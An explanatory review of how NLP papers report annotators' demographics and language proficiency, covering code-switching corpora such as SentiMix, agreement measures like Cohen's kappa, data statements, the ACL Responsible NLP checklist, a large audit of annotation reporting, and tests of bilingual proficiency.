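# Annotator demographics and language proficiency in NLP corpora: what is reported, and why self-rated or researcher-judged skill is unreliable

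## Annotated corpora and the people who label them

An annotated corpus is a collection of texts or recordings that people, called annotators, have labeled. A label can mark a word as a verb, a post as abusive or a sentence as cheerful. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, use these corpora to train and test their systems. Annotators may be linguists, students, online workers or the researchers themselves.

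Annotators have to understand the text they label, and readers of a paper usually have to trust that they do. That trust is harder to give when the text contains code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence, which is common among bilingual people. To label such text, annotators need to understand the languages and how people in a particular place combine them.

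Patwa, Aguilar and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 9*, describe the corpora behind SentiMix, a competition to build programs that detect the feeling in mixed-language tweets. One of their Spanish-English tweets runs "We all here waiting pa ke juege mex:)", meaning that everyone is waiting for Mexico to play. The corpus has two layers of labels, one for the language of each word and one for the sentiment of the whole tweet. The sentiment label here is "positive". For the words, the organisers used a scheme of eight classes, and applying it to this tweet gives:

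| Word | We | all | here | waiting | pa | ke | juege | mex | :) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | English | English | English | English | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | named entity | other |

Even this takes knowledge that a student with textbook Spanish might lack, such as that "pa ke" is a texting form of "para que". Other words are harder to classify. In "No me pushes please", another of the organisers' examples, "pushes" is the English verb "push" with a Spanish ending. The organisers label it as English, though their eight classes include "mixed", for words partly in both languages.

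For the sentiment labels, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each tweet. Each worker rated its positive and negative strength separately, from 1 to 5. The organisers subtracted the negative rating from the positive one and labelled the tweet positive if the result was above zero, negative if below, and neutral if zero. If too few workers agreed, the organisers looked at the tweet themselves and either asked for more workers or, in cases they thought trivial, chose the label. Finally, they reviewed the data and corrected anything they judged plainly wrong. A label in the finished file may therefore come from an anonymous worker or from one of the organisers.

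Patwa and colleagues give "My phone looks ratchet todo crack" as an example of a neutral tweet. In American slang, "ratchet" roughly means "trashy", and their definition of a negative tweet includes criticism of something. Someone who talks this way could reasonably read the tweet as a complaint, though the writer may just have been describing a broken phone. It would help to know who labeled it neutral and how well they knew the slang.

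### What the labels are for

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) sorts human annotation by purpose: building a resource, measuring how well people do a task that a machine also does, and rating model output.

The SentiMix organisers split 20,000 Hindi-English tweets into 14,000 for training, 3,000 for validation (checks during development) and 3,000 for the final test. Programs learn from the annotators' labels on the training tweets, then label the unseen test tweets, and the organisers compare the results with the annotators' labels. The best Hindi-English entry reached 75.0% and the best Spanish-English entry 80.6% on F1, a score that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. These scores measure agreement with the annotators, so if an annotator misread a tweet, a program that labels it correctly is marked wrong.

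Ratings of model output affect a paper's findings more directly than corpus labels do. For example, people score machine translations for fluency, and researchers cite the average as evidence that one system is better than another. If a rater cannot tell fluent Tamil from stilted Tamil, their scores distort the paper's main claim, and other researchers may have no corpus to recheck.

### Producers, transcribers and annotators

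Several groups of people contribute to a corpus, and a statement about one group's language skills does not apply to the others. Producers speak or write the material, transcribers turn any recorded speech into text, and annotators label the result.

The people who speak in a corpus and the people who label it can be different, as with the Bangor Miami corpus, which holds audio and transcripts of 56 conversations between Spanish-English speakers. For *Automatic Identification of Motivation for Code-Switching in Speech Transcripts* (2022), researchers labelled each language switch in the first 26 transcripts with the reason for it. They kept only the switches and a few lines on either side, which left 1,379 utterances. Each label is one person's interpretation of why another person switched languages, made at some distance from the original conversation.

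Tweets need no transcriber, and researchers often don't know the people who wrote them. The SentiMix organisers found their Hindi-English tweets by searching for words from a list of 10,786 Hindi tokens. Software can also do part of the annotation. In the Hindi-English corpus, an automated tool assigned the language labels and around 60 people assigned the sentiment labels.

Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong (2023), in *Representativeness as a Forgotten Lesson for Multilingual and Code-switched Data Collection*, consider both who produces the language data and who labels it. They cite studies of Turkish-English, French-English and Spanish-English bilinguals in which proficiency, meaning how well a person can understand, speak, read or write a language, affected how often and in what way people switched languages. A corpus of real bilingual speech should therefore include speakers with limited proficiency,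 but limited proficiency in annotators is a source of wrong labels.

### Agreement between annotators

Researchers usually give at least some items to two or more annotators and compare their labels. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which the annotators choose the same label. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that anyone who relies on hand-labelled data needs to show that the data are reliable, and that the usual methods take data to be reliable when the annotators agree.

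The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. It can overstate their reliability, because people who label at random also match some of the time, and more often when one label dominates. In the SentiMix test sets, about 81% of the Spanish-English tweets are positive, while the Hindi-English tweets divide almost evenly among the three labels. Two annotators picking labels at random in those proportions would match on about 67% of the Spanish-English tweets and about 34% of the Hindi-English ones.

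Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction for this, applies to two annotators. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators match and Pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

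Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 posts as positive or negative:

| | Ben: positive | Ben: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: positive | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Ana: negative | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ana and Ben match on 55 + 25 = 80 posts, so Pₒ is 0.80. Ana chooses "positive" 70% of the time and Ben 60%, so by chance both would choose "positive" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the posts and "negative" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Pₑ is the sum, 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

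Agreement between annotators varies a good deal from corpus to corpus. For *Sentiment Identification in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017), annotators judged posts in a corpus of Bengali, Hindi and English. They agreed on 64.1% of the posts, where 36.4% would be expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.44. The researchers thought this low and kept only the posts on which the annotators were unanimous. The two annotators for *Preparing Bengali-English Code-Mixed Corpus for Sentiment Analysis of Indian Languages* (2018) reached 0.83 on language labels and 0.94 on sentiment. Four annotators labelled Guarani-Spanish text for the competition described in *Overview of GUA-SPA at IberLEF 2023* (2023) and reached 0.836 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Some scales translate such numbers into words like "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that not all researchers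 accept the thresholds.

Dropping disputed items, as the 2017 researchers did, is common enough to watch for. The SentiMix organisers had two people label each Hindi-English tweet and discarded it if the labels differed, so every tweet in the released corpus has two matching labels. They report agreement of 55%. If that is the plain share of matches, kappa would be only about 0.3, since two people would agree on about a third of tweets by chance.

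*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) observes that low agreement can point to unclear guidelines or systematic differences between annotators. On subjective questions, it can also reflect honest differences of interpretation. High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because two annotators who misread "ratchet" in the same way will agree and still be wrong.

### Four sources for a claim about skill

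Kappa, then, leaves open whether the annotators knew the language well enough. For that, readers depend on what the authors write about them. A claim about skill can enter a paper in four ways, and here is an invented sentence for each, of the kind that authors write:

- The researcher asserts it: "Two annotators fluent in Hindi and English labelled the tweets."
- The annotator declares it: "Annotators rated their own reading of Hindi from 1 to 5, and we kept those who chose 4 or 5."
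- A fact about the annotator stands in for it: "All three annotators are native speakers of Hindi who grew up in Delhi."
- A test measures it: "Each annotator scored at least 32 out of 40 on a Hindi reading test before labelling began."

All four sentences could describe the same people, but the information comes from different sources. The reader cannot tell whether "fluent" is based on years of shared work or a short chat. Doğruöz and colleagues similarly contrast researchers' "subjective impressions" with systematic self-declarations and with objective measurement.

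Published descriptions of annotators are often imprecise. Patwa and colleagues describe their 60 or so Hindi-English annotators as proficient in Hindi, with Hindi as a first or second language. The order in which the annotators acquired their languages is a fact, but "proficient" is a single assertion about all of them. In the Guarani-Spanish competition, the organisers gave part of the labelling to the three annotators "with more knowledge of Guarani". This ranks three of the four annotators above the other but does not place any of them on a proficiency scale.

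A paper can also state annotators' proficiency as fact in one place and as self-report in another. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots answer in the language a user expects when the user mixes Korean and English. Six native speakers, three of each language, judged which language the answer to each prompt should be in. Oh and colleagues write in the main text that these annotators can understand and use their other language at a basic level, but in an appendix they write that the annotators reported this themselves. Anyone who skips the appendix will take it for the researchers' own finding. The consequences are probably small here, because Oh and colleagues wanted ordinary users rather than balanced bilinguals, and their guidelines told annotators to judge a prompt even without understanding all of it. The discrepancy would matter more in a corpus whose labels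 depended on understanding slang or irony.

*CodeSwitch-Reddit* (2019), a study of language mixing on Reddit, screened annotators by location and with a test. The researchers needed bilingual people to check whether posts really contained code-switching, so they offered each task in countries where the language paired with English was a national language, such as Greece for Greek and English. Living in Greece makes knowledge of Greek likely but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers then admitted only people who passed a quiz they had compiled by hand. A quiz tests performance, so it comes closer to measuring proficiency than an annotator's self-rating or a researcher's judgment, though it measures only what its questions cover.

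Quality checks on crowdsourcing sites are a weak test of language proficiency. In the Spanish-English half of SentiMix, the organisers already knew the answers for two of every ten tweets, and a worker had to get at least one of the two right. Because sentiment is partly a matter of opinion, they accepted several slider positions as correct. Such a check catches careless clicking, but a worker with limited Spanish could pass it fairly easily, especially on tweets that are mostly English.

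Proxies for language proficiency are so common that they appear even in studies of annotation. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues coded what authors report about annotators, they told coders to count annotators as native speakers if their reported ethnicity matched the language of the task. That may be a sensible way to sort incomplete descriptions, but ethnicity does not show whether someone can read a language. A reader who sees "native" in the resulting data also cannot tell whether the original authors described the annotator that way or the coders inferred it.

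Annotators' language skills are rarely tested. Doğruöz and colleagues found that the few descriptions of these skills in code-switching corpora rested on researchers' impressions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no report of language proficiency for about three-quarters of the annotation tasks they examined. A reader of an NLP corpus will therefore usually have only the researchers' claim, the annotators' own claim, a proxy for proficiency, or no information. This leaves unclear what the reader can conclude from a label.

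## What guidelines ask for and what papers report

Researchers have tried to get authors to say more about annotators, mainly through data statements and submission checklists. A data statement is a structured description that the makers of a language dataset publish alongside it. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed it in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* because developers were using data from some populations to build technology for others. Authors fill in the checklist when they submit a paper to the main NLP conferences.

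### Data statements

A full data statement covers why the creators chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts are in, who spoke or wrote them, who annotated them, and the situation in which people produced them. For annotators, *Data Statements for NLP*, an online summary of the 2018 proposal, lists six things to specify:

- age
- gender
- ethnicity
- native language
- socioeconomic status
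- training in linguistics or another relevant discipline

A *datastatement template* that authors can copy also asks for the characteristics of the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. That seems right, because whoever decided how the SentiMix annotation should treat "pushes" affected every label of that kind.

None of the six items is language proficiency. Native language comes closest, but in a bilingual corpus it covers at most half of what a reader needs. An annotator of Hindi-English tweets whose native language is Hindi may read English slang well or badly.

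The format has since been revised twice. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), Bender, Friedman and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote the second version (2021) after working with outside participants in 2020. McMillan-Major and Bender published the third in 2024, building on McMillan-Major's dissertation about what dataset designers can learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities. Bender announced the new guide as an aid for planning data collection as well as for writing the statement. Planning may be the more valuable use, because researchers who first open the template after annotation ends can rarely go back and question the annotators.

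*Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (Wang, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) presents yes-no questions in eight languages with answers that avoid the words "yes" and "no". Annotators marked each answer as yes, no or in between. The paper's data statement describes 12 annotators, two women and ten men, aged 18 to 30. All called themselves middle class, and nine worked in research related to NLP. Three were native speakers of Chinese, two of Spanish and two of Bangla. Persian, Nepali, Hindi, Turkish and Korean had one native speaker each.

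In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that native speakers did the annotation in every language, and that they found at least two annotators each for Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Bangla. The data statement, however, lists only one native speaker of Hindi and one of Turkish. It also lists the Nepali speaker as proficient in Hindi and the Persian speaker as proficient in Turkish, so these two were probably the second annotators for those languages.

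The labels may still be fine. Agreement was highest in those two languages, with a weighted kappa of 0.87 for Turkish and 0.82 for Hindi, against 0.76 for Spanish, 0.73 for Bangla and 0.67 for Chinese. But the texts differ between languages, so this is not a clean comparison of native and non-native annotators. Wang and colleagues also don't say what "proficient" is based on, and they mention no test.

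They had only one annotator each for Nepali, Korean and Persian, so they had no agreement figure for those languages. This is a common difficulty. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2025) lists limited access to qualified annotators as one of the problems particular to work on under-resourced languages.

### The ACL checklist

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main professional society in NLP, and its conferences share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced a Responsible NLP Research checklist to that system, starting with the December 2021 submission deadline. Before that, the organisers had pointed authors to separate checklists for ethics and reproducibility. The 2022 conference of ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) then made the new checklist compulsory. Its chairs explain in *New checklist for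 Responsible NLP Research* that they adapted it largely from one the machine learning conference NeurIPS used in 2021, and that they saw it as a first step in educating authors and reviewers.

Section D of the checklist concerns annotators and other human participants. In the current wording, which ACL Rolling Review last updated in October 2024, it has five questions:

| Question | Authors state whether they... |
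|---|---|
| D1 | reported "the full text of instructions given to participants" |
| D2 | reported how they "recruited (e.g., crowdsourcing platform, students) and paid participants", and discussed whether the pay was adequate |
| D3 | discussed "whether and how consent was obtained" |
| D4 | had approval or an exemption from "an ethics review board" |
| D5 | reported "the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population" |

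The checklist has no question about how well annotators know the language. An author can truthfully answer "yes" to D5 after giving the annotators' ages and countries.

D5 is also muddled, because the question is about annotators but the guidance recommends a data statement on the "author population that is the source of the data", which would normally mean the people who wrote the texts. A researcher who followed the guidance exactly could describe the people who wrote the tweets and leave out those who labelled them. The guidance does usefully request that papers say whether characteristics were self-reported, which ACL Rolling Review prefers, or inferred, and if inferred, how.

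ACL Rolling Review will not reject a paper for answering "no" to a question on the Responsible NLP Checklist if the authors justify the answer, but it will turn away submissions that systematically give neither an answer nor a reason. Only reviewers saw the answers until ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences would include their completed checklists.

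Publishing checklists should make vague answers more embarrassing, but it does not guarantee answers. All five annotator questions are blank in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* of Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026), published with a survey of NLP for social good. That is harmless if the survey used no annotators, but the completed form does not use the separate symbol for "does not apply", so readers have to guess whether the questions applied.

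Kunilovskaya and colleagues want authors to report more than is on the checklist: language proficiency for every annotation task, along with recruitment, training, expertise, pay and quality control. For tasks on subjective or socially sensitive language, they would add age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation, as long as authors don't have to collect personal data that is unnecessary or unsafe to hold.

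### Code-switching corpora, 2008 to 2023

Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong examined what papers describing code-switching data report. They searched the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive of papers, and the proceedings of the speech conference Interspeech for papers published from 2008 to 2023. They kept data produced by speakers or social media users and excluded film scripts, historical texts and artificially generated sentences. When several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the original. This left 52 studies, 25 on speech (29 datasets) and 27 on social media (39 datasets).

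For each study they marked whether the authors gave the gender, age and language background of the people involved. For speech these were the speakers and the transcribers, and for social media the users and the annotators. Counting the ticks in their tables gives:

| Group | Studies | Gender | Age | Language background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers (speech) | 25 | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) | 13 (52%) |
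| Transcribers (speech) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2 (8%) |
| Annotators (social media) | 27 | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 3 (11%) |

Authors describe the people they record much more often than the people who process the recordings. The Bangor Miami corpus is typical of the better-documented ones in reporting its speakers' gender, age and language background but not its transcribers'. This may be because linguists who record conversations are studying the speakers and have to know something about them, whereas transcribers are staff.

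The figures need some care, because the text and the tables of the review disagree in several places:

- In the text, ".06%" of the datasets had information on transcribers' language background. Taken literally, that is less than a fiftieth of one dataset. The table has ticks for two studies, and two out of 29 datasets is 0.069, or about 7%, so the printed number is almost certainly a proportion with a stray percent sign. The same slip occurs in the list of locations, where Australia, with a single study, has ".03%".
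- For annotators' language background, the text and the table both have three studies, but not the same three. The text includes a 2016 study by Jamatia and colleagues of Indian social media. The table has a tick for a 2014 Hindi-English corpus by Vyas and colleagues instead. The two are on neighbouring rows, so a tick may have slipped.
- In the text, only one social media study, by Barman and colleagues (2014), described its users' age, gender and language background. In the table that study has a tick for age alone, and Vyas and colleagues have ticks for all three.
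- The table has the locations of two Mandarin-English speech corpora the wrong way round. These are the corpora from Hong Kong and Singapore that Doğruöz and colleagues use in a speech recognition experiment on why location matters.

None of this changes the general picture, since the numbers for transcribers and annotators are close to zero under any interpretation. But anyone citing the review for what a particular corpus reported should check the original paper.

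A further reason to check is that *CodeSwitch-Reddit* has no tick for annotators' language background in the social media table, although it screened annotators by country and with a quiz. Perhaps Doğruöz and colleagues did not count screening as a description of background, which would be defensible. Either way, the table does not record tests, so a paper that screened its annotators by performance looks the same as one that reported nothing about them. Doğruöz and colleagues also give no agreement figure for their own coding, so it is hard to say how many other cells another reader would have filled in differently.

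They are most critical of the evidence behind claims about language skills. By their account, 11 of the 13 speech studies with some information on speakers' languages relied on the researchers' subjective impressions. The two exceptions were a 2020 Egyptian Arabic-English corpus by Hamed and colleagues and the Hong Kong corpus by Lovenia and colleagues (2021). They say the few descriptions of transcribers and annotators were also subjective impressions. Only one study, of Vietnamese-English speech in Canberra, gave explicit criteria for choosing the people who collected, transcribed or annotated the data.

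They don't quote the descriptions they classed as impressions. Some may have been judgments such as "fluent in both languages", and others may have been biographical facts such as "native speaker of Tamil", which is weak evidence of skill but not an impression. The two exceptions among the 13 are therefore best read as the studies that did something systematic.

Doğruöz and colleagues end with a short checklist, in which they ask how a dataset covers variation between locations, between formal and informal language, and between social groups, and how filtering the data affected that coverage. They apply the question about social groups to data collectors, transcribers and annotators as well as speakers. The checklist has no separate item for proficiency, though language background is among the social characteristics they discuss.

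### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

Kunilovskaya and colleagues wanted to survey the whole field, so they used a language model for most of the reading. They took papers from 2018 to 2025 in the main and Findings proceedings of six ACL venues and searched the titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdworker", "human evaluation" and "manually annotated". The search found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained human annotation that the model could describe.

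They counted annotation tasks instead of papers, since one paper may use students to build a corpus and crowdworkers to rate a system's output. The 1,603 papers contained 2,667 tasks. For each task, the model filled in a form with 26 categories, such as how the authors recruited annotators, how many there were, and whether they reported the annotators' ages.

#### How far to trust the model's reading

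Before running a language model on all the papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested six models on a separate set that people had already coded. Twelve academics, from master's students to professors, coded the tasks in this set, and at least two people read each paper. They discussed disagreements to agree on one answer per category, and a third person decided where necessary. The resulting reference set has 72 tasks from 41 papers and cost about €6,300 in staff time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human coding.

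The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does. Averaged over the categories, the model's alpha against the reference answers was 0.606. The alpha between two people coding independently was 0.585.

The model's slightly higher score does not show that it reads papers better than people do, because the two numbers come from different comparisons. The human figure compares one person's uncorrected answers with another's, while the model's figure compares its answers with ones that several people had discussed and corrected. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore also compared the model with the individual human answers from before the discussions, and got 0.602. On that evidence, the model agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other, which is not very often.

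The average also hides large differences between categories:

| Category | Alpha, person against person | Alpha, model against agreed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age reported | 0.949 | 0.858 |
| Gender reported | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| Language proficiency | 0.549 | 0.641 |
| Recruitment | 0.518 | 0.384 |
| Level of expertise | 0.353 | 0.399 |

It is easy to tell whether a paper reports age and gender, because it either gives the numbers or doesn't. Proficiency is harder. The model matched the agreed answer on 84.4% of the 64 tasks compared, and its ten errors are a lot for a category that authors report for only about a quarter of tasks. Errors in both directions would largely cancel out in the total, but if the model tends to overlook a mention of "native speakers" in an appendix, the true rate is higher than the published one.

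#### What authors reported

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors usually reported how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks), how expert the annotators were (86.5%) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). Authors reported language proficiency for 24.0% of tasks and training for 18.7%. Counts elsewhere in the paper put proficiency slightly lower, at 633 of 2,667 tasks (23.7%). By the same counts, authors gave annotators' age for 144 tasks (5.4%) and gender for 165 (6.2%).

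The high figure for expertise may overstate how often papers describe their annotators' expertise. It includes tasks labelled "general language task", meaning work that needs no special knowledge. Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave this label to 1,061 tasks, about 40% of the total. The label describes the work, and the paper may contain nothing about the annotators' expertise.

Something similar applies to education, which the model marked as reported for 1,064 tasks. It was told to do so whenever it rated the annotators' expertise as high, and it gave that rating to 855 tasks. If it followed the instruction, at least four-fifths of the education figure comes from papers that describe annotators as experts of some sort. Papers that actually state the annotators' schooling may be much rarer.

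Proficiency had five possible values, and the 633 tasks where authors reported something divide up like this:

| Value | Tasks | Share of the 633 |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 506 | 80% |
| Non-native (some stated level, such as "fluent", B2 or C1) | 65 | 10% |
| Mixed (native and non-native) | 53 | 8% |
| Medium | 9 | 1% |

When authors report proficiency, four times out of five they say that the annotators are native speakers, or give something that the coders treated as equivalent. The coders accepted a matching ethnicity as equivalent, so some of the 506 may have been counted on ethnicity alone, and the published counts don't show how many.

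The audit groups "B2", "C1" and "fluent" together as "non-native". B2 and C1 are levels on a European scale of language ability, and people can earn certificates for them by examination, but "fluent" may be only a guess. The audit's scheme has no field for how a level was established, so its counts cannot show how many annotators, native or non-native, ever took a test. Even if all 65 non-native tasks had test results behind them, they would make up only 2.4% of all tasks.

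The basis of a proficiency claim is easily lost. Kunilovskaya and colleagues state in their main text that all 12 of their own coders "were proficient in reading academic English", but in an appendix that all 12 "reported fluent English proficiency", which is a self-rating. Oh and colleagues did the same thing in their study of Korean-English prompts. The risk is slight for Kunilovskaya and colleagues' coders, who were academics reading papers in their own field.

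Kunilovskaya and colleagues expected papers to say more about annotators for tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and humour, where background plausibly affects the answer. Papers mentioned native-speaker status somewhat more often for these tasks, but still for fewer than 35% of them, and overall reporting was no better than elsewhere. Papers that used people to rate model output left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that built a dataset.

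#### Before and after the checklist

The checklist came out around 2022, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared 766 tasks from 2018–2021 with 1,901 from 2022–2025. The last column of this table adds the checklist question that covers each item, where there is one.

| Authors reported... | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | Checklist question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | D1 |
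| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | D2 |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | D5 |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | D5 |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | D5 |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | none |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | none |

Reporting increased for every attribute between the two periods. The number of tasks reporting annotators' age rose from six to 138, about a ninefold increase in share, but more than nine in ten recent tasks still have no age or gender information. Proficiency was missing for 82.4% of tasks in the earlier period and 73.8% in the later one.

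The checklist could explain the large rises in reporting of guidelines and pay, but it has no question on proficiency or training. Reporting of both still rose by about eight points, slightly more than for age and gender, which the checklist does cover. This looks more like a general improvement in reporting habits.

The mix of tasks also changed. Crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0%, while the share done by specified groups such as students, experts or colleagues rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Authors may find it easier to describe people they know.

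To look for an effect more formally, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that compares a trend before and after some event. They first gave each task a score, the share of applicable items that its authors had reported. If 12 items apply to a task and the authors report six, the score is 0.5. Then they fitted this equation:

score = a + b × time + c × post + d × (time × post)

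Here "post" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on. The coefficient b is the yearly improvement before the checklist, c is any jump when it arrived, and d is the change in the yearly improvement afterwards. With c and d set to zero, the equation gives the reporting expected if the old trend had continued. If the checklist worked at once, c should be large, and if it worked gradually, d should be positive.

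They found steady improvement from 2018 to 2021, a modest jump in 2022, and then slower improvement than before. For several reasons, this pattern doesn't show that the checklist had little effect or slowed improvement.

The projected line is based on only four yearly averages, from 2018 to 2021. It also has to fail eventually, since the score cannot go above 1.

There is also no comparison group of similar papers whose authors never saw the checklist, so its effect can't be separated from that of other changes around 2022. NeurIPS had published its own checklist in 2021, the ACL conferences were moving to the shared reviewing system on different schedules, and the number of tasks that rate model output was growing fast. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined the growth in rating tasks because authors describe these tasks less fully. They found that scores for dataset-building tasks and rating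 tasks levelled off at about the same time, so the growth in rating tasks cannot fully explain the levelling off.

Among the three largest conferences, EMNLP was already fairly high in 2018, while ACL and especially NAACL began much lower and caught up before 2022. All three have since levelled off at similar values. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have had a standardising effect, but state that their design cannot establish causation.

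In any case, the score is too coarse for this purpose. Age and gender count towards it only for tasks on subjective or social language, so for most tasks a perfect answer to D5 would not raise the score. Language proficiency counts for every task, but the checklist has no question about it.

#### What the audit leaves out

Searching by keyword favours papers that mention annotators in the title or abstract, and these papers probably describe annotation more carefully than most. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their keyword-selected papers with a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues, of which 1,085 contained annotation they could code. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, and the largest gaps were 16 points in one direction and 18 in the other. They found that neither sample had consistently higher rates, but still warn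 that their reporting rates may be too high.

They also left out all workshops and LREC, a large conference on language resources. This matters for code-switching because at least ten of the 52 studies in Doğruöz and colleagues' review appeared at LREC, and others at workshops. The audit therefore reflects general NLP practice better than the practice of people who build bilingual corpora, who may or may not be more careful about language background. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not record the language of each task, so nobody can use their data to compare, say, English with Tamil.

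Finally, some of the researchers behind the 2,034 tasks without proficiency information presumably tested their annotators, or knew them well, and saw no reason to mention it, so the missing information does not show that they ignored proficiency.

### An example of fuller reporting

As a model of good practice, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint passages from a 2023 paper by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues on detecting online attacks in social media data from Singapore. Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators through the freelance platform Upwork, screened them with example questions, trained them, and asked them to fill in a short survey about themselves. From this the reader learns that:

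- 11 annotators were Indonesian and two Malaysian, and one declined to say
- all of them lived mainly in the country of their nationality
- ten were women and four were men
- eight were aged 18–29 and six were 30–39
- all had intermediate or fluent English, 12 had native or near-native Indonesian, and six had intermediate or better Malay

They describe ethnicity in the annotators' own words, since the survey let people type their answers. They also report that three annotators labeled each of 15,000 comments and that agreement was low. All three agreed on whether a comment was an attack for 49.4% of comments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.314.

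This much detail lets a reader find problems that a shorter description would have hidden. The comments come from Singapore, but none of the 13 annotators who gave a nationality was Singaporean, and all of them lived in Indonesia or Malaysia. They may have missed local slang or local targets of abuse.

Eight of the 14 annotators apparently had less than intermediate Malay. If Haber and colleagues had assigned the Malay comments without regard to skill, about 15% would have gone to three annotators below that level. That figure probably overstates the problem, because Malay and Indonesian are closely related, and Haber and colleagues may well have matched comments to annotators. The skill levels probably come from the survey, which would make them the annotators' own ratings.

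## How language proficiency is measured

"Fluent" and "intermediate" describe annotators accurately only if the labels match what those people can do in the language. Linguists and psychologists have several instruments for measuring this, each covering part of language knowledge. The right instrument for an annotation project depends mostly on what the annotators will do.

### The parts of proficiency

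Neveu and Gollan (2024), in *Predicting naming scores from language history*, describe proficiency as how quickly, accurately and easily a person retrieves words and structures, and how easily they use the language in different situations. They separate proficiency from language dominance, meaning which of a bilingual's languages is stronger. Dominance is relative, so a person can be dominant in Spanish but know little of it if they know even less English.

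Researchers usually divide proficiency into reading, listening, speaking and writing. Annotation rarely requires all four. Someone who labels tweets has to read them, a transcriber has to listen and spell, and someone who composes model answers for a chatbot has to write. Few annotators have to speak the language, although interviews test speaking.

All of these skills depend on vocabulary and grammar. To understand "pushes" in "No me pushes please", an annotator needs to know Spanish grammar as well as the English word. *LexMAL*, which presents a test for Malay, distinguishes vocabulary breadth, the number of words a person knows, from depth, how well they know them. An engineer who knows "ratchet" only as a tool knows the word, but not well enough to label "My phone looks ratchet todo crack".

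A single proficiency score hides differences in how people learned a language and how they use it. *Measuring bilingualism* (Marian and Hayakawa, 2020) describes two hypothetical bilinguals. The first is a native English speaker who started Spanish at college and seldom meets Spanish speakers, but reads and writes it very well from years of studying its literature. The second heard both languages from birth and often switches between them at home, but has a limited Spanish vocabulary because everything outside the home happens in English. The first would probably do better on a Spanish vocabulary test, but the second may well be the better choice for labelling Spanish-English tweets.

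The difference between measures also appears in large samples. *The BEST Dataset of Language Proficiency* (de Bruin, Carreiras and Duñabeitia, 2017) covers 650 adults in the Basque Country, where many people grow up with Basque and Spanish and learn English at school. It contains four measures of proficiency in each of the three languages: a five-minute interview, a picture-naming test, a yes/no vocabulary test and a self-rating. The paper compares these measures using the correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. The square of r is the share of variation that the two sets have in common.

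The interview and the naming test agreed best, with r = 0.82 for Basque and 0.73 for English. Still, nearly half the variation in English scores on one was unrelated to scores on the other. De Bruin and colleagues also used each of four measures to sort the participants into two groups by their Basque and English scores. The four sortings agreed at an average kappa of only 0.38. Including the self-rating may have lowered that average, but De Bruin and colleagues still concluded that researchers should combine measures.

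### Naming pictures

The Multilingual Naming Test (MINT) consists of 68 black-and-white drawings that the participant names aloud, once in each language. The drawings get harder, and *Parallel activation of multiple languages in trilinguals* gives "bed" as an easy item and "anvil" as a difficult one. In the scoring Neveu and Gollan describe, a participant who has trouble recognising a picture can get a hint about its meaning and still be marked correct, but the item counts as wrong if the tester has to give a hint about the sound of the word.

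The test's designers left out cognates, words that sound alike in the two languages, because knowing one would give away the other. According to *When a seven is not a seven* (Tomoschuk, Ferreira and Gollan, 2019), the designers also left out objects more familiar in one culture than another. The word "abacus", for example, is rare in English but more common in Mandarin, because Chinese schools teach with the abacus.

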